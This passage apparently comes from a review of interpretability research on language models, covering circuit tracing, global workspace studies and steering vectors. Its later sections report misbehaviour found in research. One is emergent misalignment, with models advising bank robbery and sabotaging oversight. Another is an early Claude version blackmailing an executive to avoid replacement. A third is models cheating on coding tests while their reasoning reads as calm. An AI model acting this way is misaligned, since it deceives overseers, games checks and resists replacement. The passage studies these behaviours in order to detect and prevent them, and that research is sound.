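With 500 randomly chosen units, the sampling error on 70% is only about four percentage points. The definition of having one main meaning matters far more. In the 2023 project, a language model wrote an explanation of each unit, and the researchers scored how well the explanation predicted the unit's activations. Having one main meaning is an easier standard. For example, a unit might have an activation of 5 on one picture in a thousand, always a V shape, and 0.1 on the other 999. "V shape" is clearly its main meaning, but its weak activations add up to about 100, compared with 5 for the strong one. Zvi likewise warns that the rise from 1.7% to 90% compares figures that aren't measured the same way.

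According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. His main objection, as the Hindustan Times reports it, is that knowing part of what a unit does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, even if every label is right. For example, a unit for pointed objects could be part of a plan for taking over the world whenever it is active together with a unit for socks.

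The example is deliberately silly, but the difficulty is real because later layers respond to combinations of units. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of units, and we could label every unit correctly and still not know which pairs have a special effect. Cammarata's answer is that understanding accumulates as it does in a crossword, where each solved entry restricts the ones that cross it. But a wrong entry restricts them too, so one mislabelled unit could lead researchers to mislabel others.

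*Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, includes harsher criticism from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch. It also quotes Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because Hilton's is about whole mechanisms and Cammarata's is about labels.

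No one had independently checked the audits by early November 2026. Van Rooyen (2026), in *AI's black box may not be so black after all*, reports that South African experts called the findings unverified. The essay hasn't been peer reviewed, the audit figures depend on the thresholds chosen, and the technical companion paper wasn't yet out when the essay appeared.

Separate research, including the work of Arora and colleagues on circuits of ordinary units, gives the general idea some support. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) found a unit in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The method relies on attention heads that spread their attention widely and depend little on what each word is. Their combined output is close to a simple sum over the preceding text, so one can calculate from the weights which words raise or lower a unit's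 activation. This is a cleaner case than the V shape because nobody had to guess the unit's meaning from the examples that activate it most strongly.

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), a single-author preprint, is less encouraging. It covers the 3,072 ordinary units in the last block of GPT-2 Small and gives names to 27. Five reset the prediction towards function words such as "the", ten suppress wrong candidates, five detect structural boundaries, and seven each monitor one aspect of the language. The factual knowledge that these units route remains entangled across the other 3,040 or so. GPT-2 Small is an old and small model, and Cammarata says that bigger models have narrower units. But Balogh also required each named unit to have a role in a procedure, not just a label, and by that standard fewer than 1% of the layer's units are readable.

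### Tracing a circuit

Anthropic's circuit tracing is an attempt to describe the procedure. It combines the two approaches that neuroscientists have often treated as rivals, since its parts are patterns across many units and its results are wiring diagrams. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) explains the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. This relative of the sparse autoencoder reads the vector entering a layer and imitates what the ordinary units there would compute, using a small number of active features. Each feature can write to all later layers.
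2. Put the transcoder in place of the ordinary units. The result is a replacement model.
3. Run one prompt through it. Correct the replacement model's errors on that prompt by adding the missing amounts, and hold the attention heads' choices of where to look fixed at what they were in the original.
4. Calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. With attention fixed, this is a simple product. A feature with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.3 contributes 0.6.
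5. Remove the features that hardly affect the answer, then label the rest by hand and group similar ones. The diagram that remains is called an attribution graph.
6. Change the features in the original model and see whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is necessary because the replacement model is a different network from the original. For the 18-layer model used to develop the method, the largest replacement model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time.

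*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It might have done this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have learned to output "Austin" whenever "Dallas" and "capital" appear together, since the words often do.

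The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas and for states activated a group of features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated another group that promotes the names of capitals in general. Together, the two groups activated features that promote "Austin". The Dallas features also connected directly to the "Austin" features, without going through Texas.

Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the features for Texas with features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and left the prompt unchanged. The model answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople". Replacements that weren't American states sometimes had to be applied more strongly. This is effectively an interchange intervention, and it's good evidence for the two-step route, because a model that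 relied only on the shortcut would have kept answering "Austin". It also shows that the second step works for places the prompt doesn't imply.

The model used a less familiar procedure for arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it used one route to estimate the sum and another to work out the last digit from 6 and 9. Combining the two gave 95. When someone asked the model how it had found the answer, its reply described carrying the one, the method taught in schools.

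Anthropic hasn't released Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on the same model, but they can try the method on others. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* describes transcoders for GPT-2 Small with 589,824 features in total. Arora and colleagues traced circuits through ordinary units without a replacement model. On the same kind of question about cities and capitals, they found small sets of units that carry out steps such as getting from a city to its state. That agreement matters more than a repetition would, because both the method and the model differed.

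### How researchers choose their cases

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they present come from that quarter, and even there they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's post about the work, understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of tens of words.

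A quarter is a respectable rate for a new method, but it measures how often researchers were satisfied with an explanation, not how often the explanation was correct. The prompts were also not a random sample of what people ask. Researchers pick questions like the one about Dallas because they can guess the intermediate step and would recognise it in the graph.

One well-tested case can establish that a mechanism exists. The California experiment refutes the claim that language models never take an unstated intermediate step, and the V shape, if it holds up, refutes the claim that the cat-and-car unit mixes two things arbitrarily. Neither result shows how common such mechanisms are. If tracing tends to fail where the model's procedure is diffuse, the published successes will make models look tidier than they are, and publishing more successes won't correct this.

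Cammarata's sample of 500 units is better in this respect, because he didn't choose them for being easy to interpret. A comparable study of circuits would draw prompts at random from ordinary use, set the criteria for success beforehand and report every failure, much as Lindsay recommended for the tools of neuroscience.

### Describing larger parts

Neuroscientists also map brain regions, and *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for language models. It groups sparse autoencoder features that respond to the same tasks into 270 "parcels", mostly in Gemma2-2B, a small open model from 2024. Parcel 14 responds to contradictions. Short descriptions of the parcels predicted which new examples would activate them, and did so better than descriptions of random groups. Suppressing the parcels linked to an ability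 also lowered the probability of right answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels did.

So the parcels are more than arbitrary clusters, but the number 270 isn't a discovery about the model. Sun and colleagues considered between 10 and 300 parcels and took the number with the best combined score. Because 270 is close to the top of that range, a wider range might have given a different map.

Researchers can use a theory of the brain, instead of a clustering program, to decide what larger part to look for in a model. Global workspace theory holds that many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, mostly without access to one another's results. A small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace, where all the processes can use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives balance and breathing as examples of what goes on outside the workspace,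 and a plan to go shopping as an example of what goes on inside.

Applied to a language model, the theory predicts that some internal representations have the following properties together:

- The model can report them in words.
- It can call them up or hold them on purpose, for example when a prompt tells it to.
- It uses them for reasoning in several steps.
- Many different tasks can draw on the same representation.
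- They make up a small part of the model's activity, and routine processing goes on without them.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such representations in Claude with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a system would change if each input changed very slightly. The lens measures the effect of a model's activations on the words it later produces, averaged over many texts. In simplified form, the score of a word is

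Σ (activation of unit *i*) × (average effect of unit *i* on the word)

Suppose slightly increasing a unit's activation raises the later score of "Texas" by 0.9 per point of activation in one text, 0.6 in another and 0 in a third. The average effect is 0.5, so an activation of 4 adds 2 to the score. Because it uses an average, the lens shows which words a pattern generally makes the model more likely to produce later, even if the model doesn't produce them this time. In the Dallas prompt, one would hope to see a word like "Texas", which the model uses without ever writing it.

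The representations found in this way make up what Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space, which lies in a band of the model's middle layers. Bownds (2026) reports in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the J-space had all five properties Gurnee's team tested for.

These five results aren't equally informative. The lens selects representations by their effect on words, so it's unsurprising that the model can report them. Their use in reasoning is stronger evidence, because a pattern could easily prepare the model to say a word without contributing to any other task. The division between the workspace and everything else is harder to judge. A lens that works through words may miss a representation that has no convenient word, and that representation would then be classed as routine processing even if the model reasoned with it. Cammarata's V shape shows that networks can have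 such concepts.

The resemblance is also functional. The theory attributes sharing in the brain to long-distance loops that keep a piece of information active. A transformer has no such loops within a single pass, though its attention heads can fetch earlier results and it can read the words it has already written. Predictions that depend only on sharing may therefore apply to language models, but predictions about how long a thought lasts or how it fades probably won't.

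Anthropic invited outside experts to comment on the study, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who had developed the brain version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and that the study changed partly as a result. This improved the study, but it was not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, so other groups can now run the five tests on models that Anthropic didn't train.

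## Whether the explanations help to predict and steer behaviour

Labelling a model's units, tracing one of its circuits or finding a shared workspace in it should help people predict and change what the model does. But people can already do both to some extent by studying its past behaviour, writing a different prompt or training it further. An explanation of the internals is useful in practice only if it adds something to these methods.

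### Fair tests

A forecast should be made before anyone has run the model on the new cases, and it should be more accurate than a forecast based on past behaviour alone. Suppose a chatbot has given harmful advice in 2% of conversations about money. Its past behaviour alone would suggest a rate of 2% for next month. A measurement of the chatbot's activations would improve on that forecast if it identified the conversations that will go wrong, or showed in advance that the next version will fail in 20% of them. Forecasts made without looking inside the model can be hard to beat. McCoy and colleagues, for example, predicted from the training task alone which ciphers language models would get wrong.

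Steering should pass three tests: it should change the intended behaviour, preserve the model's other abilities, and work better than a prompt or further training. The second test is necessary because you can stop a model from giving harmful advice by damaging it until it writes gibberish. The third matters mostly to engineers, because a scientist can learn what a direction in the activations does even if a prompt would have the same effect more easily.

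### Steering step by step

The simplest method needs only averages:

1. Collect texts that show a trait, such as flattery, and similar texts that don't.
2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations in one layer.
3. Average the activations for each set, and subtract the mean without the trait from the mean with it. The difference is the steering vector *v*.
4. As the model writes, replace the layer's activations *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength.

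In a layer with two units, if the mean activations are (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without it, *v* is (2, 0). Its second entry is 0 because the second unit's average is the same in both sets. With α = 0.5, activations of (1, 2) become (2, 2). A negative α pushes the model away from the trait, so with α = −0.5, activations of (4, 2) become (3, 2). Researchers can also remove the part of the activations that lies along *v*, which turns (4, 2) into (0, 2).

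The vector includes every average difference between the two sets. If the flattering texts are also longer, adding the vector may make the model's answers longer too. Researchers find a suitable strength, α, by trial and error. Adding the vector has no effect if α is too small, but if α is too large, the later layers receive activations unlike any in training and the text becomes incoherent.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an automated version called persona vectors, which Chen and co-authors at Anthropic introduced in 2025. The method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. Developers can then use the resulting vector to monitor the trait, or subtract the vector to suppress the trait if further training has introduced it by accident. Another group extracted ten such vectors, two for each dimension of the "Big Five" model of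 human personality, and found that they could combine traits by adding vectors.

Persona vectors can also help predict how training data will shift a model's traits. Suppose the model's mean activations are (2.5, 1) on the answers in a training set and (1, 1) on its own answers to the same questions. The difference, (1.5, 0), points along the flattery vector, so one would expect the training to make the model more flattering. Someone could also predict this by reading the answers, so a fair test would compare the vector's prediction with one from a person or another language model that has rated the same answers for flattery. The vector would be most useful for data whose effects are hard to guess by reading.

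### Honesty in the models of 2023

Zou and colleagues made an early attempt to pass these tests in their 2023 work on representation engineering. They used TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that people may get wrong because of common misconceptions. The table shows the percentage of questions that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 answered correctly.

| Method | 7B | 13B |
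|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Variant of an earlier steering method | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Fixed honesty vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| Training the model towards more honest activations | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| New vector for each question | 47.9 | 54.0 |

For the last row, Zou and colleagues ran each question once with an instruction to answer truthfully and once with an instruction to answer untruthfully, and used the difference between the activations. This takes more than three times as much computation. The fixed vector, which is closest to the method described above, helped much less.

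They report that telling the models to be truthful did not raise the scores, so steering beat this prompt. A different prompt, which asked the model to say in words how true each answer was, did better. When the replies were turned into numbers, the 13B model chose correctly 50.3% of the time. Reading a truthfulness direction from its activations hardly improved on this, giving between 49.6% and 54.2% depending on the texts used to find the direction. The advantage was much larger for the 7B model, where reading the direction gave at least 55.0% and asking gave 32.2%.

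In a second experiment, Zou and colleagues used several statistical methods to look for a direction in the same model that tracks how good a situation is for the people in it. The direction from logistic regression was the most accurate at telling better situations from worse ones, but adding it to the activations had little or no effect on the model's writing. Another direction worked well both for telling situations apart and for steering the model, but removing it caused no noticeable drop in accuracy.

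The unit that gives the most accurate reading of a signal may be useless for steering behaviour. Suppose one unit carries a noisy signal that later layers use, and another carries a cleaner copy that they don't use. A method that looks for the most accurate reading will select the second unit, but changing that unit won't affect the network's behaviour.

Zou and colleagues also partly checked the effect on other abilities. They trained the models to represent less immorality and power-seeking, then had them play text adventures that reward both. The 7B model's immorality score fell slightly, from 100.2 to 93.5, and its average game reward barely changed, from 19.5 to 19.4. Their detector for immorality was less reliable, because it also responded to the phrase "use the gun" in harmless text.

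### A persona behind broad misbehaviour

In 2025 Betley and co-authors trained GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, to write insecure computer code. The model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. It is a good test for interpretability because few people would have predicted it from the training data.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, showed that bad advice on a single subject has the same effect. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers about car maintenance, for instance, and then asked it for ways to make money quickly. It suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. To find out what had changed inside the model, they did the following:

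1. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o.
2. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful training, and ranked the features by how much their activity had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features. They kept the ten that produced the most misalignment with no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.
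4. They read the texts that activate each of these ten most strongly.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. It also responds to prompts that try to get round a chatbot's rules by giving it a different character to play. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the badly trained models better behaved.

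OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that subtracting the feature almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information. When the researchers added enough of the feature to cause misalignment, the answers were sometimes incoherent or stopped abruptly. The paper calls this kind of steering a "blunt instrument" compared with further training.

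Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters, including bad ones, from the text it first trains on. Training it on bad advice then strengthens whatever makes such advice more likely, such as a malicious or sarcastic character. That character would also give bad advice on other subjects, such as recommending bank robbery.

Other findings also support this explanation. The same misalignment appeared in OpenAI's o3-mini after reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad advice to copy. This would be expected if training strengthened a character the model already had. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". Different features also produced different kinds of misbehaviour. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more illegal suggestions but not more factual errors, while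 adding a feature for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors.

The features also partly accounted for differences between the trained models. Models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more satirical or absurd answers than models trained on subtly wrong advice, and had more activity in a feature for sarcasm in fiction. However, this comparison used only one training run per dataset, and Wang and colleagues say they have a limited understanding of how the features lead to the behaviour.

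Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with public weights. Steering a well-behaved model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models the same way brought them back to nearly their original rates of misalignment. They also searched a million web documents from a collection used for training, and the documents most closely linked to the features were about villains, domination and harmful agency.

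This shows that the effect isn't unique to GPT-4o. The document search is weaker evidence about where the features come from, because documents that activate a feature may not have created it. To test that, someone would have to train a model without such documents and see whether the feature still forms.

### Whether the feature gives early warning

Wang and colleagues found that activity in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models they examined from the others. This is weaker evidence that the feature can predict misalignment than it seems, because they had ranked the features by how much each one's activity rose in nine of those misaligned models. However, they say that a single misaligned model is enough to identify the most relevant features, in which case the other models would be a fairer test.

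Their experiment with mixed data comes closer to a forecast. They kept the training set the same size and varied the share of bad examples. With 5% bad examples, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the models gave no misaligned answers in the test. Misalignment appeared at 25% for subtly wrong health advice and 75% for insecure code.

It is unclear what the feature indicated at 5%. The models may have been misaligned too rarely for the test to detect. If a model gives one malicious answer in 1,000, a test of 440 answers will miss the problem about 64% of the time. Or the models may have been harmless, and the feature may have shown only the direction in which more bad data would push them. Either warning could be useful to developers, but they would need to respond differently to each.

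A fair test would set the alarm level in advance and apply it to new training runs, including harmless ones likely to set off a false alarm, such as training a model to write crime novels. It would also compare the alarm with a person reading a sample of the data. If 5% of the examples are bad, a random sample of 100 will contain about five. The reader would easily spot advice never to see a doctor, but might miss a subtle error about a drug. The feature could be better at catching such errors.

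One result suggests that the toxic persona feature can reveal misalignment that a standard test misses. Wang and colleagues also trained a model that cheated on programming tasks. It scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 questions, but the feature had become more active, which would have given a developer who had run only that test a reason to look further. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

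All this concerns a problem that people already knew about and could easily provoke. Wang and colleagues tried to depend less on this by ranking the features on the training data alone, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona and three sarcastic features still ranked in the top 100. But someone who didn't know what to look for would have to recognise that those four were the worrying ones, and many features have innocent explanations.

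### Two ways to repair the model

Wang and colleagues also found that further training easily reverses emergent misalignment. After training on 120 examples of secure code, the model previously trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time, which amounted to a single ambiguous case. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%. Someone could use either method without knowing that the toxic persona feature exists.

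Subtracting that feature is therefore a poor alternative to a few minutes of training. A later method works better. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the features whose activity had fallen most after the harmful training. The largest fall was in a feature that responds to plain explanatory prose and to the marker that opens each of the chatbot's answers. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model tested. Other abilities besides coherence are worth preserving, but restoring this feature comes much closer to meeting all three conditions than subtracting the toxic persona did.

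Subtracting the restoring features from the original model mostly failed to make it malicious. Dupré la Tour concludes that harmful training strengthens bad characters, which drive the misbehaviour, and weakens the model's usual character as a helpful assistant, which protects against it. The first study's explanation was correct but incomplete, because it had looked only at features that rose and so missed this weakening.

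### Emotion vectors in Claude

Researchers have also applied steering to concepts from human psychology. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories in which a character feels that emotion. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

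To check that the vectors track meaning and not just vocabulary, researchers varied the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. A detector for frightening vocabulary would not have shown this pattern, because the words stayed nearly the same.

Next, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between activities, using every ordered pair from a list of 64. From its choices they calculated an Elo score for each activity, as chess federations do for players. On the usual Elo scale, if one activity scores *D* points more than another, the model should choose it with probability

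1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

They then added emotion vectors while the model read half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. If the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, the first change would raise its chance of choosing the steered one to 77%, and the second would lower it to 15%.

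They also measured, without any steering, how closely each vector's activity followed the model's preferences. Across 35 emotions, this correlation was a good predictor of how much steering with the vector changed those preferences (*r* = 0.85). This is a more demanding test than showing that one chosen vector works, because the prediction could have failed for any of the 35.

The 35 predictions are not fully independent, though. Most of the emotion words are either pleasant or unpleasant, and a single direction for pleasantness might account for most of the pattern. Anyone could guess that bliss would make an activity more attractive and hostility would make it less so. A better test would compare the vectors' predictions with predictions based only on people's ratings of how pleasant each word is. If the vectors' predictions were more accurate, the vectors would provide information about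 this model that we couldn't get from the words' meanings alone.

### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) summarises the same team's tests of more serious behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns from a company's messages that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials of this kind, though the released version rarely does. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it.

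Steering moderately toward anger increased blackmail, but steering strongly toward it made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it nothing to threaten with. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. These results fit the labels well, since an angry person might ruin their own plan and a less nervous one might take more risks. The anger result also shows that doubling the vector needn't double the effect, even though the steering formula is linear.

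In another test, the model had to write programs to meet requirements it couldn't satisfy honestly. Adding the "desperate" vector made it cheat more often. In some cases its written reasoning still seemed calm and methodical, so someone monitoring only the text would have missed the desperation. Anthropic therefore proposes measuring such vectors during training and use, as a warning that a model is about to misbehave.

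There is still little evidence for this use. The calm-sounding cheating occurred when researchers had steered the model towards desperation. In an example without steering, the desperation vector's activity rose with each failed attempt, jumped when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. To show that the vector is useful for prediction, researchers would have to measure it before the model mentions cheating, over many attempts, and count the false alarms. They should also test whether it predicts cheating better than the number of failed attempts does, since that number alone may be enough.

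### Taking jealousy apart

In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, Shou and Guan (2026) tried to divide jealousy into its causes. According to psychologists, we feel jealous when someone does better than us, and more so when the activity is important to how we see ourselves. Shou and Guan call these factors superiority and relevance, and looked for them in eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

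They found a vector for each factor from 200 pairs of stories that differ only in that factor. In one pair, the narrator sings off-key in both stories, and the next singer amazes the audience in one and forgets the words in the other. They then removed the overlap between the vectors. For example, if superiority were (1, 1) and relevance (1, 0), removing the part of superiority that lies along relevance would leave (0, 1).

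The models rated the jealousy in new stories from 1 to 5 while Shou and Guan added or subtracted the vectors for superiority and relevance. Both vectors changed the ratings as expected. A control vector, made from stories set on a Tuesday or a Thursday, had little effect at the same strength, so merely disturbing the activations doesn't explain the changes. Superiority and relevance both make the narrator's situation worse, so a better control would be a vector for something bad but irrelevant to jealousy, such as illness.

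Shou and Guan interpret superiority as a switch that turns jealousy on and relevance as an amplifier. They also report that jealousy in the models' activations is close to a weighted sum of the two factors. But these are different accounts. In a sum, relevance adds to jealousy even if nobody has done better than you, whereas an amplifier with the switch off does nothing. A good fit to a sum can't decide between them. Shou and Guan assigned the correct ratings for their stories by a rule that works like a switch and an amplifier, and a sum fits even those ratings fairly well:

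| Has someone done better? | Is the activity important to you? | Rating by the rule | Best-fitting sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5 | 4.25 |
| yes | no | 2 | 2.75 |
| no | yes | 1 | 1.75 |
| no | no | 1 | 0.25 |

If the four cases are equally common, the sum explains 79% of the variance. To distinguish between the accounts, a researcher could test the last two rows by adding relevance to stories in which nobody has done better.

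Shou and Guan also suggest monitors that would detect an AI system secretly envying its users. Their experiments don't support this yet, because the models were rating how much jealousy a story called for. A model could represent someone else's jealousy without anything similar affecting its own actions. The work on Claude is stronger here because it measured choices, blackmail and cheating.

### Editing a fact in the wrong place

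In the work on factual recall that Vilas and colleagues cite, Hase and co-authors found that the location of a fact in a GPT model, as identified by activation patching, was no guide to where an edit would work. For example, if patching shows that a model carries "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in certain layers, those layers are not necessarily the best place to change the weights to make the model output "Rome". This was unexpected because editing facts ought to be an easy use of interpretability.

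This can happen even if the location is correct. Suppose a model outputs whichever city has the highest total score, and layer 5 adds 3 to the score for "Paris" while the other layers add nothing. Patching correctly identifies layer 5. But someone can edit layer 8 to add 4 to the score for "Rome" without changing layer 5. The model will then output "Rome", so an edit can override a behaviour at a layer that had no part in producing it.

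Vilas and colleagues hope that knowing the full sequence of steps by which the model recalls a fact would have led to better edits. But even a correct account of all those steps wouldn't necessarily identify where the fact is easiest to change.

### Comparison with simpler methods

On the 2025 benchmark AxBench, writing a prompt was the most effective way to steer, and sparse autoencoders lost to simpler methods.

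This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' report that sparse autoencoders helped them make progress faster than simpler kinds of representation engineering did, but the tasks are different. In AxBench, the researcher knows which concept to add, and someone who wants a model to talk about bridges can just ask it to. Wang and colleagues began with a model that had turned malicious for no obvious reason and needed to find out which of millions of possible concepts had changed. A list of features helps with that kind of search, even if it's a poor tool for steering towards a concept chosen in advance.

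Prompting can't always replace internal methods. It may be the best way to get a known behaviour from a cooperative model, but it doesn't reveal which feature harmful training has strengthened, and it is of little use for detecting dishonesty if the model's answers can't be trusted.

### What successful steering confirms

If adding a vector changes a behaviour and suitable control vectors don't, the vector affects that behaviour, but its name may still be wrong. One of the ten features that best repaired OpenAI's misaligned models responds to death notices and expressions of deep remorse, and OpenAI labels it "sad news". Few people would conclude from this that well-behaved models are sad. The feature may make answers more serious and so less sarcastic, or the label may miss what the feature does.

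A steering vector can also change behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Steering often pushes activations further than ordinary text does and, like the edit to layer 8, may override a behaviour without changing its cause. To help check for this, Zou and colleagues also recommend removing the direction to see whether the behaviour suffers, and then restoring it to see whether the behaviour recovers. If the model does equally well without the direction, it wasn't relying on that direction, even if adding more of it has a strong effect.

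Steering can succeed without a good explanation, because it requires only two sets of texts and a subtraction, and further training doesn't require even those. A correct explanation may also fail to offer a practical way to change the behaviour, as the facts in GPT show. So whether steering succeeds is, on its own, only weak evidence for or against an explanation.

Steering is much better evidence for an explanation when it produces a result that rival explanations don't predict. The persona explanation does fairly well by this standard. If harmful training had only taught GPT-4o to give wrong answers, adding the main feature behind the misalignment should have caused factual errors. Instead, it caused illegal suggestions, as a villainous persona would. The explanation of jealousy does less well so far, because making the story worse for the narrator in almost any way might have raised the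 ratings.
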